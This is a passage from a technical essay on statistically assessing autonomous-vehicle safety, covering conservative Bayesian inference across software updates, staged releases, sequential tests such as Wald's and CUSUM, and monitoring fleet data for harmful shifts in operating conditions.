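Old evidence therefore helps, but at a rate of about eight to one. That figure is best treated as an illustration, because the paper leaves out the proof and its numbers are hard to reproduce. Without any winter evidence, the problem reduces to the single-release formula, which gives 82.7 per cent after 200 clean summer scenarios, whereas the paper gives 84.4. A worst-case method shouldn't give a higher figure than the formula. The study also uses the plain no-worse premise, not unconditional improvement.

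The value of φ is the weakest part of the example. The researchers support it with the smaller share of adverse situations in summer (9 per cent, against 14 per cent in winter). That is a good reason to expect summer to be safer, but they give no formula for deriving 90 per cent from those shares.

Suppose that the vehicle is ten times as likely to fail in an adverse situation as in an ordinary one. If the ordinary failure rate is 1, the weighted average is 0.14 × 10 + 0.86 × 1, or 2.26, in winter and 1.81 in summer. Summer would be worse only if the failure rate in ordinary situations rose by about half, perhaps because more cyclists and children are on the streets. The assessor should therefore mainly judge whether that could happen, and the shares of adverse weather don't help much with that judgment.

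The study holds the software fixed and leaves updates to future work. Developers usually face a harder problem, because a city has decades of weather records but there are no comparable records of how a new release will behave.

### Learning a separate rate for each condition

Popov, also at City, thinks conservative inference is wrong to start from a single overall failure rate for the vehicle. His dynamic assessment instead estimates the failure rate in each operating condition and the share of miles driven in each, then combines them with the weighted-average formula.

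The two parts can use different data. Cars of the same type run the same software, so Popov pools the whole fleet's miles and crashes to estimate the crash rate in a condition such as heavy rain. But each car has its own owner and routes, so it uses only its own miles to estimate how often it drives in heavy rain. Each car sends its counts to the manufacturer, which adds them up and sends back updated rates that the car uses to calculate its own risk.

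This could make safety warnings more precise. If the fleet is safe on average but cars that spend half their time on the most dangerous roads are not, the manufacturer could issue warnings or restrictions for only those cars instead of recalling the whole fleet. Differences between cars matter less for a robotaxi company that can send any car anywhere, but it could use the same calculation for different cities.

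*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) uses the five hypothetical cars from earlier to show that a single rate can hide a rise in estimated risk. After 100 clean miles for each car, the estimated risk falls in any model with a single rate but rises in Popov's model.

The prior for the mix of conditions works like 100 imaginary miles, 10 of them in the most dangerous condition. The prior for the crash rate in that condition works like 2 crashes in 301 miles. The cars then drive 500 miles, including 127 crash-free miles in the dangerous condition. The estimated crash rate there falls by 30 per cent, to 2 crashes in 428 miles, but the condition's estimated share of the driving rises from 10 to 23 per cent. The expected crash rate across all five conditions rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 per 1,000 miles.

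Whether this is sensible depends on why the mix changed. If the cars' owners have started driving on harder roads, the estimate should rise. If test engineers chose those roads for one week, the new mix is a poor guide to future use, and the clean miles in the dangerous condition are evidence of safety. The model gives the same estimate in both cases, so somebody has to decide which miles represent future driving.

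Popov looked for real data to test the method, but the American, British and German accident databases didn't contain enough detail. The invented crash rates are also thousands of times higher than Waymo's rate of injury crashes. For a real fleet, a few million miles would be enough to measure the mix of conditions very accurately, but the crash rates in rare conditions would remain uncertain for much longer.

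Popov's model also assumes that evidence about one condition reveals nothing about the others. As he acknowledges, a fault that makes the car miss pedestrians at night may also make it miss them in rain. When he allows the rates to rise and fall together, very high overall rates become more likely, so ignoring this correlation can make the vehicle look safer than it is. A single-rate model goes to the opposite extreme, in effect treating an incident-free mile on an empty motorway as equally good evidence about a crowded junction in the rain.

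Dynamic assessment doesn't solve the problem of software updates either. It adds up the miles driven in each condition, but Popov doesn't give a rule for which miles still count after the software changes. Dividing the miles by condition might help. If engineers could show that an update affects only night driving, they could keep the daytime counts and restart the night-time ones. They would rarely be able to show this for a retrained network, so they would again have to ask how likely it is that the new release is no worse, this time for each condition.

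### Is the conservative method really conservative?

Popov also argues that conservative inference can be too optimistic. Using the same five cars and 500 crash-free miles, he calculates the probability that the crash rate is below 3 per 1,000 miles. The conservative method gives 92.6 per cent, an ordinary Bayesian model with a single rate gives 91.2 per cent, and his own model gives 76.3 per cent. The conservative method reports the worst case over all priors, so its probability shouldn't be higher than either of the others.

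But the calculation uses the wrong input. The engineering goal is 1 crash per 1,000 miles, and under Popov's own prior the cars have only a 2.8 per cent chance of meeting it. He instead enters 82.1 per cent, the prior chance that the rate is below 3 per 1,000 miles. With 2.8 per cent, the same formula gives a confidence of about 7 per cent, far below the confidence from either of the other models, so the example doesn't refute the theorem.

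Popov's model also gives different results from the others because it assumes that driving will become harder. Conservative inference guarantees a worst case over priors only if the mix of driving conditions stays the same. Its defenders can fairly object that Popov compares answers to two different questions, but his practical warning still holds. A developer who applies the single-rate answer to a fleet whose driving has become harder will be too confident, however cautious the prior.

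In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that the method is too "brittle" to be useful after even one or two accidents. This second criticism is much stronger. In his example, two crashes in 500 miles reduce the conservative confidence that the rate is below 2 per 1,000 from 41 per cent to about 3 in 100,000, whereas his own model gives 34 per cent. This drop has the same cause as the jump to 1.6 billion miles after one death: under the worst prior, a good vehicle is almost perfect, so it would be very unlikely to crash twice.

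An assessor who doesn't think the vehicle is either almost perfect or bad can state a further belief, such as a probability that its rate lies somewhere in between. That would rule out the most extreme priors and make the result less pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that further justified beliefs lead to less pessimistic claims. But each new belief needs its own defence, and the method was attractive mainly because it needed so few.

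Popov's model needs far more input from the assessor, who has to supply a complete prior for the crash rate in every condition and another for the mix of conditions. In the dangerous condition of his example, the estimate after the test was 2 crashes in 428 miles, and both crashes came from the prior. For a safe fleet, estimates for most rare conditions would depend on the prior in this way for years. It would make sense to combine the approaches by separating the conditions, as Popov does, and taking the worst case over priors within each one. That would probably require many miles in the rare conditions.

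### Where φ could come from

φ is an input to all the theorems, not something they derive. Lowering it from 99 to 80 per cent adds about 150 million miles to the test of B, so a developer who wants to reuse old evidence needs a good argument for the exact value.

One source of evidence is the record of past updates. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues suggest looking at how often a change that engineers had verified as safer turned out to do harm. Suppose a developer's last 30 updates were all no worse than the releases they replaced. A simple Bayesian rule, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, gives a 31 in 32 chance, or 97 per cent, that the next update will also be no worse. Reaching 99 per cent takes 98 good updates in a row, or about 11 years at one every six weeks.

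The developer would also have to know that those updates were no worse. This is impractical for deaths, since detecting even a doubled rate takes about 1.5 billion miles per release. The record could cover more frequent events, such as injuries, but small increases would still go undetected. φ would therefore depend on the assumption that an update that doesn't cause more injuries doesn't cause more deaths either.

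Testing before release is another source. Zhao and colleagues mention accelerated simulation, libraries of regression tests (which check that the new software can still do what the old software could) and limits on how the network may change during training. The earlier example of a paired simulation test shows how such testing could give a probability. The new release removed 15 failures and added 5, so an assessor who starts with no view about which release is better would be about 99 per cent sure that the new one fails no more often.

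That figure applies to failures in the simulator, which has its own mix of scenarios and counts every failure equally. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the result doesn't carry over to serious crashes on the road, and that if it doesn't, the update is as likely to be worse as better. Then φ falls to about 94 per cent. With 69 million clean miles on A, B would need about 85 million miles of its own, or 14 weeks of driving for the whole fleet, so even this fairly small doubt about the simulator adds more than two release cycles.

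A reliability growth curve could also supply a prior. Zhao and colleagues think this would be a proper use of one, but only if its past predictions had been right as often as their confidence levels implied. Predictions made with 99 per cent confidence, for example, should have come true about 99 times in 100. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence levels.

The "no worse" premise also fails to distinguish an update that raises the death rate by 1 per cent from one that multiplies it by ten. Many routine updates probably make almost no difference to deaths and are about as likely to be very slightly worse as very slightly better. For such an update, φ should be close to 50 per cent, and the theorem would then require about 300 million miles on B, even though the update posed hardly any danger. A more useful premise might be that B's rate is at most twice A's,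 which engineers could support with much higher confidence. This premise would need its own theorem, and the assessor would have to show that A was safe enough for B to be acceptable even at twice A's death rate.

Finally, the theorem covers only one change, but a fleet's software changes many times. If each of ten updates has a 99 per cent chance of being no worse than the version before it, the confidence that the tenth is no worse than the original release could be as low as 90 per cent. Most of a company's mileage comes from releases several updates back, so most of its evidence is subject to this accumulated doubt.

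## Releasing in stages and watching for a worse version

Simulations and miles driven by earlier releases usually leave some doubt about whether a new release is worse than the one it replaces, and only driving with the new release can remove that doubt. Releasing in stages limits how many people are exposed to a possibly worse release in the meantime. The developer installs the new release on a small share of the vehicles, monitors how they drive, and then extends it to more vehicles, keeps it at that share, or withdraws it.

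### Setting the size of a stage

Software companies have released updates in stages for years. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a phased release as a series of randomised experiments in which a growing share of users gets the new version. Apple's App Store, for example, can spread an update over seven days on a fixed schedule. Releasing in stages exposes fewer people to a faulty update but delays a good one.

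A developer can set a mileage limit for a new release based on the harm it is prepared to risk. Suppose the old release has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's pooled rate, and the developer thinks the new release could at worst double that rate. Each million miles on the new release could then cause 0.67 extra crashes on average, so a limit of 1.5 million miles keeps the expected number of extra crashes to about one. In a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week, 5 per cent of the vehicles would cover that distance in five weeks.

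Li and colleagues automate a similar calculation. The developer sets a budget for total harm across all stages and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. After each stage, a Bayesian model estimates how much of the budget the release has used. The algorithm then picks the largest next group that keeps the risk of exceeding the budget within its limit. If the developer accepts a 5 per cent risk over five stages, each stage can add about 1 per cent. The basic model treats outcomes as normally distributed, which suits averages over thousands of users better than a small number of crashes.

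The developer can also limit where and when the new release drives. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of testing at several companies, found no universal threshold for moving forward. Companies combine measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, which can lead to more testing, a redesign or a release restricted to certain conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests temporarily deactivating a system on particular stretches of road if monitoring shows that the risk there is too high. Writing down the rules for expanding or withdrawing the release before the stage begins helps, because a team that has already seen the results can usually find a reason to continue.

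### How clean miles can justify a larger stage

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses a form of conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how far a fleet may drive next, given how far it has driven without a mishap. A mishap is any event the assessor wants to avoid, such as a crash caused by the driving system.

In the simplest version, the assessor states only a probability P that the system will never cause a mishap. Otherwise it has some unknown mishap rate λ. If the fleet has driven T miles without a mishap, the chance of at least one in the next k × T miles is

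(1 − P)(x − x^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)x), where x = e^(−λT)

The assessor doesn't know λ, so the method uses the value that makes this chance largest. A very dangerous system would probably have had a mishap already, and a nearly perfect one is unlikely to have one soon, so the worst case is between the two. With P at 80 per cent and k at 3, the worst-case chance is about 10 per cent, so a fleet with a clean record can drive three times as far again at that level of risk.

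The table shows how confident the assessor must be at the start for various growth factors.

| Next stage compared with all clean driving so far | P needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In one of their examples, the assessor is 80 per cent confident that a vehicle has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Each test vehicle drives 10,000 kilometres a month. At that accident rate, the chance of an accident in the first 100 vehicle-months is at most 1 per cent, so the method treats the rate as practically zero. One vehicle drives for a month without an accident, which justifies using three vehicles in the second month. If they have no accidents either, the fleet has four accident-free vehicle-months, which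 supports 12 more. The example uses nine vehicles in the third month. If they also have no accidents, the total rises to 13, which supports another 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 months for the nine vehicles, again with at least a 90 per cent chance of no accident.

There is no earlier driving to use as evidence for the first month, so its worst-case chance of a mishap is 20 per cent, equal to the assessor's full initial doubt. This is a good reason to begin with one vehicle.

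The method limits the probability of any mishap in a stage, which isn't quite the same as limiting expected harm. If the fleet kept driving after a mishap, then by the same worst-case reasoning a stage with a 10 per cent limit could have an average of about 0.25 mishaps. The method also doesn't account for how serious the mishaps would be.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If k is 3, a fleet of constant size that has driven for a year without a mishap can continue for three more years. If the company has been adding vehicles at a steady rate and keeps doing so, the fleet can continue for only one more year.

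Bishop and colleagues recommend the method for the early period of a public-road system, and for systems that do simple jobs in controlled places such as mines. One mishap destroys the confidence, so the method can't handle a large fleet that has minor crashes every week. It also assumes that the software and its use stay the same. If the software is updated between stages, the new version may be worse, and a single test vehicle can't sample every region where the fleet will later drive.

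### Withdrawing a bad release instead of proving a good one

In the blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, Templeton argues that developers don't have to prove a vehicle safer than human drivers before they deploy it. They should test it as much as they can with simulators, tracks and safety drivers, then let customers use it while they monitor its record, and pull it back if incidents are too frequent.

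Templeton compares this to licensing a teenager. The driving test is basic, and everyone knows that new drivers crash more than experienced ones, but the authorities license them anyway and revoke the licence if their record is bad enough. He estimates that an average person goes about 20 years between accidents reported to an insurer, so no driving test could measure a teenager's accident rate. He also points out that developers will replace the software long before any version drives enough miles for a full proof of safety.

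The argument depends on whether a release should be presumed safe before there is enough evidence. Requiring developers to prove safety first keeps a good release off the road until they have that evidence. Under Templeton's rule, a bad release stays on the road until there is enough evidence against it, and the risk falls on passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, most of whom never agreed to take part.

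Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that some uncertainty will remain at deployment but set stricter conditions. Developers need good evidence beforehand that the expected risk is acceptable. After deployment, they must investigate near misses as well as crashes, and act without waiting for several fatal crashes. Koopman and Wagner also question the comparison with human licensing, because licensing relies on long experience of how people's judgement matures. A flawed release also affects every car that runs it, not just one car as with a teenager who has poor judgement.

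I don't think the objection defeats staged release, because a fleet can't collect road evidence on a new release without driving it. But how well tracking and withdrawing works is limited by how quickly the tracking detects a worse release.

 

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

An ordinary test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has that rate only for a single check at a time chosen in advance. If the test is used every morning to compare a release's crash count with the tolerated rate, each further check adds another chance of a false alarm for an acceptable release. A false alarm on day 12 stops the rollout even if the count would have looked normal by day 20.

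For a standard two-sided test with evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8 per cent after two checks, 14 per cent after five and 25 per cent after 20. Daily checks over a six-week release raise it to roughly 30 per cent, and checking indefinitely makes a false alarm certain. The six-week figure is lower than the 88 per cent that independent checks would give because each day's total includes the data from earlier days.

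*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes engineers at Netflix repeatedly applying tests designed to be used once, in the hope of catching faults early. It simulates 100 comparisons between two identical versions, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, each set to a 5 per cent error rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while the paper's sequential test raised none.

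### Wald's test for event counts

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test designed for repeated looking in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares how well two failure rates explain the data so far. Suppose the developer tolerates 1 event per million miles and wants to detect a rate of 2. Under the constant-rate model, the probability of k events in t million miles at rate r is

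e^(−rt) × (rt)^k / k!

Dividing the probability at rate 2 by the probability at rate 1 cancels most of the terms:

ratio = 2^k × e^(−t)

log ratio = k ln 2 − t

Each event therefore adds 0.693 to the log ratio, and each million miles subtracts 1. The alarm sounds when the ratio reaches 20, or a log ratio of 3.00. After 3 million miles, 8 events give 8 × 0.693 − 3 = 2.55, which is too low, and 9 events give 3.24, so the ninth event triggers the alarm.

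Wald's test also has a lower limit. If the ratio falls to 1/20, the data are 20 times as likely under the tolerated rate as under the doubled one, and the developer could then widen the release. While the ratio is between the two limits, the stage continues.

| Miles driven | Events expected at the tolerated rate | Alarm in a one-time 5% test | Alarm in the sequential test | Widen the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
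| 1 million | 1 | 4 or more | 6 or more | Not yet possible |
| 3 million | 3 | 7 or more | 9 or more | 0 |
| 10 million | 10 | 16 or more | 19 or more | 10 or fewer |
| 20 million | 20 | 29 or more | 34 or more | 24 or fewer |

At any given mileage, the sequential test needs a few more events than the one-time test because it lets analysts check the data at any time.

If the true rate is 2 per million miles, the alarm sounds after about 8.4 million miles on average and about 17 events, twice as many as the developer would tolerate. If the rate is 10 per million, it sounds after about 560,000 miles and five or six events. A much worse release therefore comes off the road much sooner, as Templeton wants.

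The number of events before an alarm is the same however rare the event is, so we can estimate the public risk raised in the objection. If the test counted deaths, with the human rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles as the tolerated rate, a release twice as deadly would drive about 700 million miles and kill about 17 people before the alarm. A test that counts deaths is therefore not an acceptable way to decide when to withdraw a release.

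Small stages make detection slower. The whole fleet drives 6 million miles a week and would cover 8.4 million miles in about ten days, but 5 per cent of the fleet would take 28 weeks. Within the 1.5-million-mile stage described earlier, the test would have only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 events per million miles, though it would almost certainly detect a tenfold increase. A small first stage therefore mainly protects against disastrous releases.

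Counting events that happen more often, such as near misses, can reveal a worse version sooner. If some kind of near miss normally happens 100 times per million miles, the test would detect a doubling after about 84,000 miles, which 5 per cent of the fleet drives in two days. The developer would still need evidence that more near misses of that kind mean more crashes.

### The test as a bet

The ratio can also be read as the wealth of someone who starts with $1 and bets that the release is bad. This wealth shrinks by about one millionth with every mile and doubles with every event. If events happen once per million miles, the average gain from the doublings balances the loss from the miles, so the bet is fair. If the release is safer than that, the bettor loses money on average.

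Suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching $20. A fair bet that starts at $1 has an average value of $1 whenever the bettor stops. If the chance of ever reaching $20 were 10 per cent, those cases alone would bring the average to $2, which is impossible. So the chance is at most 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

This makes the test anytime-valid, meaning that the 5 per cent bound holds for the whole life of the release, whether the developer checks once a month or after every mile, and whatever its reason for stopping. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so a release with the doubled rate has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching that limit.

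The bettor has to choose an alternative rate, and a bet on a doubling grows slowly if the true increase is smaller. In *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, Lindon and Kallus (2024) spread the initial stake over many possible rates. Their test will eventually detect any lasting difference from the tolerated rate, but it is slower to detect a doubling. With a simple setting of their formula, raising the alarm at 3 million miles takes 11 events instead of 9.

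### Running the old and new releases side by side

A fixed tolerated rate can cause false alarms when driving conditions change. In the earlier example of dry and wet seasons, the event rate rose from 1.645 to 2.35 per million miles even though the software hadn't changed. If the developer kept 1.645 as the tolerated rate in permanently wet weather, an unchanged release would have about a 90 per cent chance of eventually setting off the alarm.

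One solution is to replace t in the formula with the number of events expected over the miles driven, calculated by multiplying the miles in each condition by the tolerated rate for that condition and adding the results. Lindon and Kallus's version allows this, but the developer has to know the tolerated rates. Running the old release at the same time removes that requirement.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) explains the idea with an example from Wald. To compare two guns on a windy day, a tester fires them at the same target at the same moment, so that each gust affects both. Similarly, if a new release drives 20 per cent of the miles and is as safe as the old one, each event has a 20 per cent chance of coming from the new release. Rain that triples the number of events triples it for both releases, so the chance stays at 20 per cent.

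If the new release has twice the old rate, its share of events rises to 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or one third. A bettor who expects a doubling multiplies the stake by (1/3)/0.2, or 1.67, after an event on the new release, and by (2/3)/0.8, or 0.83, after an event on the old one. As before, the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20.

The next table shows the average result when the new release's true rate of injury crashes is twice the old rate. The calculation uses an old rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and a total of 6 million miles a week for the whole fleet.

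| Share of miles on the new release | Injury crashes before the alarm, both releases | Extra crashes caused by the new release | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 65 | 11 | 14 weeks |
| 50% | About 55 | 18 | 9 weeks |

Releasing to the smaller share causes fewer extra crashes but takes longer to expose the problem. Both times are longer than a six-week release cycle, so a developer on that schedule would usually miss a doubling of injury crashes if it relied on this comparison alone.

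The coin-toss calculation works only if the two releases face equally difficult driving. If the new release crashes twice as often as the old one but starts in a city with half the usual crash rate, the two will appear equally safe. Random assignment helps prevent this. For example, a computer could choose at random each morning which vehicles at each depot run the new release, and the dispatch system could then assign trips without regard to software. The two groups will still differ by chance, but neither will be systematically given easier trips, so a lasting difference in crashes is probably due to the software.

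Assignment can go wrong. Lindon and Malek mention an online experiment that unintentionally dropped some users of the new version from the data, where the chance of being dropped depended on a user's results. They recommend continuously checking each group's share of units against the plan. If the new release is planned for 20 per cent of vehicles and the logs show 15 per cent, engineers should find out what happened to the missing vehicles before they trust the crash comparison.

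Randomisation doesn't stop one group of cars from affecting the other, although Li and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. If a car with the new release stalls in a junction and a car with the old release hits it, the crash is counted against the old release.

### Precedents in software and robotics

Netflix uses side-by-side tests of this kind for its streaming software. It randomly assigns some users to a new version and others to the existing one, and stops the rollout if the new version does worse. Lindon and colleagues describe two faults that their sequential tests caught with a 1 per cent false-alarm limit. The first was a delay in starting videos, which the test detected after about 65 seconds. The second was a bug that stopped some videos from playing at all, which the test detected in 11 seconds from a drop in successful starts. The company's previous one-time tests would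 have taken 30 minutes or more. With the coin-toss method, Lindon and Malek report taking less than a second to catch a bug that affected about 60 per cent of devices.

A 2026 study applied sequential tests to robots. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compared two policies, which are the learned programs that control a robot, on household and workshop tasks such as clearing a counter. One policy had broad training before it learned the task, and the other had learned only that task. After each pair of trials, the test updates the bettor's wealth:

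new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (score of policy 1 − score of policy 0))

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the test sets the stake before the result is known. Policy 1 is judged better if the wealth reaches 20. If policy 1 is no better, the probability of this happening is at most 5 per cent. A developer looking for a regression could swap the two policies and test whether the old one is better.

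The researchers ran the test on results that another team had collected from five simulated tasks and five tasks on real robots. When each trial was scored by how much of the task the robot completed, the test needed 598 of the 2,000 simulated trials and 286 of the 500 real ones. These totals include all the trials for the one task in each set that remained undecided. When trials were scored only as success or failure, the same family of tests needed 1,488 simulated trials and 388 real ones. Partial scores contain more information per trial, and counting near misses on the road is attractive for the same reason.

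### What is harder with vehicles

Netflix can detect a fault in seconds because its users start so many videos. A fleet may need weeks to collect a few dozen injury crashes, and conditions can change a lot in that time. Lindon and colleagues warn that one of their methods, which assumes a fixed distribution of the time between events, becomes doubtful when events arrive slowly. They suggest using the coin-toss comparison instead.

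Crash reports can also arrive late, for instance when a passenger notices an injury days afterwards. If a release has had 9 events in 3 million miles but the developer has heard about only 7, the log ratio is 1.85 instead of 3.24, and the alarm doesn't go off. Late reports are even more dangerous at the lower limit. A release that seems to have driven 3 million miles without an event would qualify for a wider rollout, even if two reports were still to come. The developer can use every report immediately to decide whether to withdraw a release. But before widening the rollout, it should count only miles old enough for the reports to be complete.

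Crashes on the road are less independent than the model assumes. Counting the three Waymo vehicles that drove into one construction zone as three events instead of one would have multiplied the bettor's wealth by eight.

A developer will also want to watch several kinds of event. Four tests, each with a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, could together have nearly a 20 per cent chance of raising one. Raising each test's threshold from 20 to 80 brings the total back to 5 per cent, but makes every test slower to raise an alarm.

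The absence of an alarm does not prove that a release is safe. The log ratio rises on average only if the true rate is above 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 events per million miles. A release with a rate of 1.3 is 30 per cent worse than the developer tolerates, yet it would reach the limit for widening before the alarm about three times in four. Reaching the limit for widening is evidence against a doubling of the events that the test counts, in the conditions where the release has driven. A release could reach it by having few minor crashes in dry weather and still be more likely to cause a fatal crash in the rain.

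## Detecting harmful changes in operating conditions from fleet data

Once a release has reached the whole fleet, the software stays the same for some weeks while the weather, traffic and streets keep changing. Most of these changes do little harm, but the developer needs a timely alarm for those that raise the risk above a tolerance set in advance.

### Changed inputs or higher risk?

A developer could test whether the inputs (the scenes the fleet encounters) have changed, or whether the risk has risen. Testing the inputs is much easier, because every mile supplies data and nobody has to wait for a crash. But the inputs change all the time. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish road-test scenes from two different weeks, with the same software and region. It was right 53.3 per cent of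 the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and with about 20,000 test scenes that difference is far too large to be chance. For scenes from two different regions, it was right 66.5 per cent of the time. A monitor that reacted to any change in the inputs would probably raise an alarm every week.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore changes that leave performance largely intact. One of their experiments shows that the size of a visible change is a poor guide to how much harm it does. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then corrupted the images. Blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them was not consistently harmful, but moving the digit within the image was, although this would hardly trouble a person.

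A test for change can also miss harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a test that checks for any departure from a stable stream of data. When harmful conditions were present from the start, the test raised no alarm because nothing changed afterwards. It also gave similar results for a slow, harmless drift and a slow, harmful one.

Tests on inputs still help show what changed. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose testing medical AI for a change in the data first, and testing its performance only if the data have changed. For a fleet, it seems safer to run the risk test all the time, because a risk test that runs only after the input test detects a change would miss any change the input test missed.

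### Comparing two bounds

The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needs a loss between 0 and 1 for each unit of driving. The loss could be 1 if a 1,000-mile block contains a near miss and 0 if it doesn't. The risk is then the expected loss, or the probability that a block contains a near miss. Because conditions drift, each block may have its own risk, so the test uses the average so far:

running risk after t blocks = (risk₁ + risk₂ + … + riskₜ) / t

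The two hypotheses are:

- **no harmful shift:** the running risk never exceeds the reference risk plus the tolerance;
- **harmful shift:** at some point it does.

Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the developer estimates both with a margin:

1. From labelled reference data, calculate an upper bound U on the reference risk. It has at most a probability δ₁ of being too low.
2. After each new block, calculate a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk. The probability that this bound is ever too high, at any time, is at most δ₂.
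3. Raise an alarm when Lₜ is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If both bounds are correct and no harmful shift has occurred, Lₜ can't exceed U plus the tolerance. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which has a probability of at most δ₁ + δ₂ over the monitor's whole life. The sequence of lower bounds is one side of a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the developer checks it. The version for drifting conditions allows the risk to change in any way but assumes that the losses are independent.

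Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on photographs with artificial fog. Their classifier gave each photograph a set of possible labels, tuned to omit the correct one at most 10 per cent of the time. They used 1,000 photographs as the reference and tolerated an increase of 5 percentage points in that error rate. Only the thickest of the three levels of fog consistently set off an alarm.

### A fleet with a good record

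Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week, or 1,000 blocks. In a reference period of 13 weeks, 1,300 of its 13,000 blocks (10 per cent) contain a near miss. With δ₁ at 2.5 per cent, the upper bound on the reference risk is about 10.5 per cent. The developer tolerates another 1.5 points, so the alarm goes off when the lower bound on the running risk passes 12 per cent.

The risk then doubles to 20 per cent, perhaps because roadworks have spread across the city. A lower bound that has to hold at all times needs a margin of roughly 3.5 standard errors here, compared with about 2 for a single look. If the doubling happens on the first day of monitoring, the bound passes 12 per cent after about 300 blocks, or just over two days:

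0.20 − 3.5 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 306) ≈ 0.12

If the rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent after 26 weeks, the alarm takes nine weeks to go off, by which time the average over all 35 weeks is only 12.6 per cent. After a full year at 10 per cent, the alarm would take 17 weeks.

More data would not remove this delay, which comes from the hypothesis being tested. After 26 good weeks, the true running risk stays within the tolerance for the first four and a half bad weeks. An alarm in that time would count as false, even though the fleet's current risk has doubled.

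### Detecting a recent change

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk at every step instead of the running average. They use the betting form of a sequential test, in which a bettor's wealth grows when losses exceed the limit. This tests the right hypothesis, but a long good record can still delay detection. In the example, a bettor who expects a rate of 20 per cent and uses fixed stakes would multiply their wealth by 0.20/0.12, or 1.67, after a block with a near miss, and by 0.80/0.88, or 0.91, after a block without one. Their wealth would shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in each good week. After 26 such weeks, they would need some 35 bad weeks just to recover their starting wealth. Timans and colleagues let the stakes depend on past results, which can reduce these losses.

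The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method avoids the problem by topping the bettor's wealth back up to $1 whenever it falls below that. The bettor therefore has at least $1 to bet when conditions get worse, however long the good record has been.

The top-ups weaken the guarantee, because a bettor who keeps receiving money will eventually reach any target by luck. The method will therefore raise a false alarm at some point, and the developer can control only how often this happens. Statisticians evaluate such change-point methods by the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed and the average delay in detecting a real change.

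The top-ups add at most $1 per block. If the bet is fair or unfavourable to the bettor, the bettor's average wealth at the alarm can't exceed the average amount paid in. An alarm at $52,000 therefore takes at least 52,000 blocks on average, or one year, even if the risk stays at the 12 per cent limit. If the risk rises to 20 per cent, the wealth reaches $52,000 after roughly 400 blocks.

| Good weeks before the risk doubles | Delay with the running average | Delay with CUSUM |
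|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 days | 3 days |
| 26 | 9 weeks | 3 days |
| 52 | 17 weeks | 3 days |

CUSUM can miss small increases in risk, because with these bets the wealth grows on average only if the risk is above 15.7 per cent. A lasting rise to 14 per cent is over the limit but might go unnoticed for a very long time, whereas the running average would reveal it in about four weeks if it were there from the start. Betting on a smaller increase fixes this but makes large increases slower to detect.

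Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest restarting their own test instead. The developer begins a new test at every step, keeps the old ones running, and raises an alarm when any of them does. The test that began just after the change has no good months in its average. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. Starting one test a week with δ at 2 per cent gives at least 50 weeks. (This assumes that the reference bound is correct. If it is too low, every restarted test inherits the error.)

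A developer with no separate reference period can use the method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023). It calculates one range for the risk forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the latest, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. With the forward range alone, the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change. Adding the backward range removes that growth, and comparing the two ranges also gives an estimate of when the change happened. In one simulated run, the average of the data rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the method detected the change 464 observations later. Halving the size of a change makes the delay about four times as long. The method needs enough data from before the change, so it can't detect bad conditions that have been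 present from the start.

Real incident records can be hard to divide into periods. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied a change-point method to 128 months of autonomous-vehicle incidents, then grouped the months by a second method. The two groupings had an agreement score of 0.025, where 1 means they are identical and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper describes its methods as converging, which is hard to reconcile with agreement so close to chance.

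### Using frequent events in place of crashes

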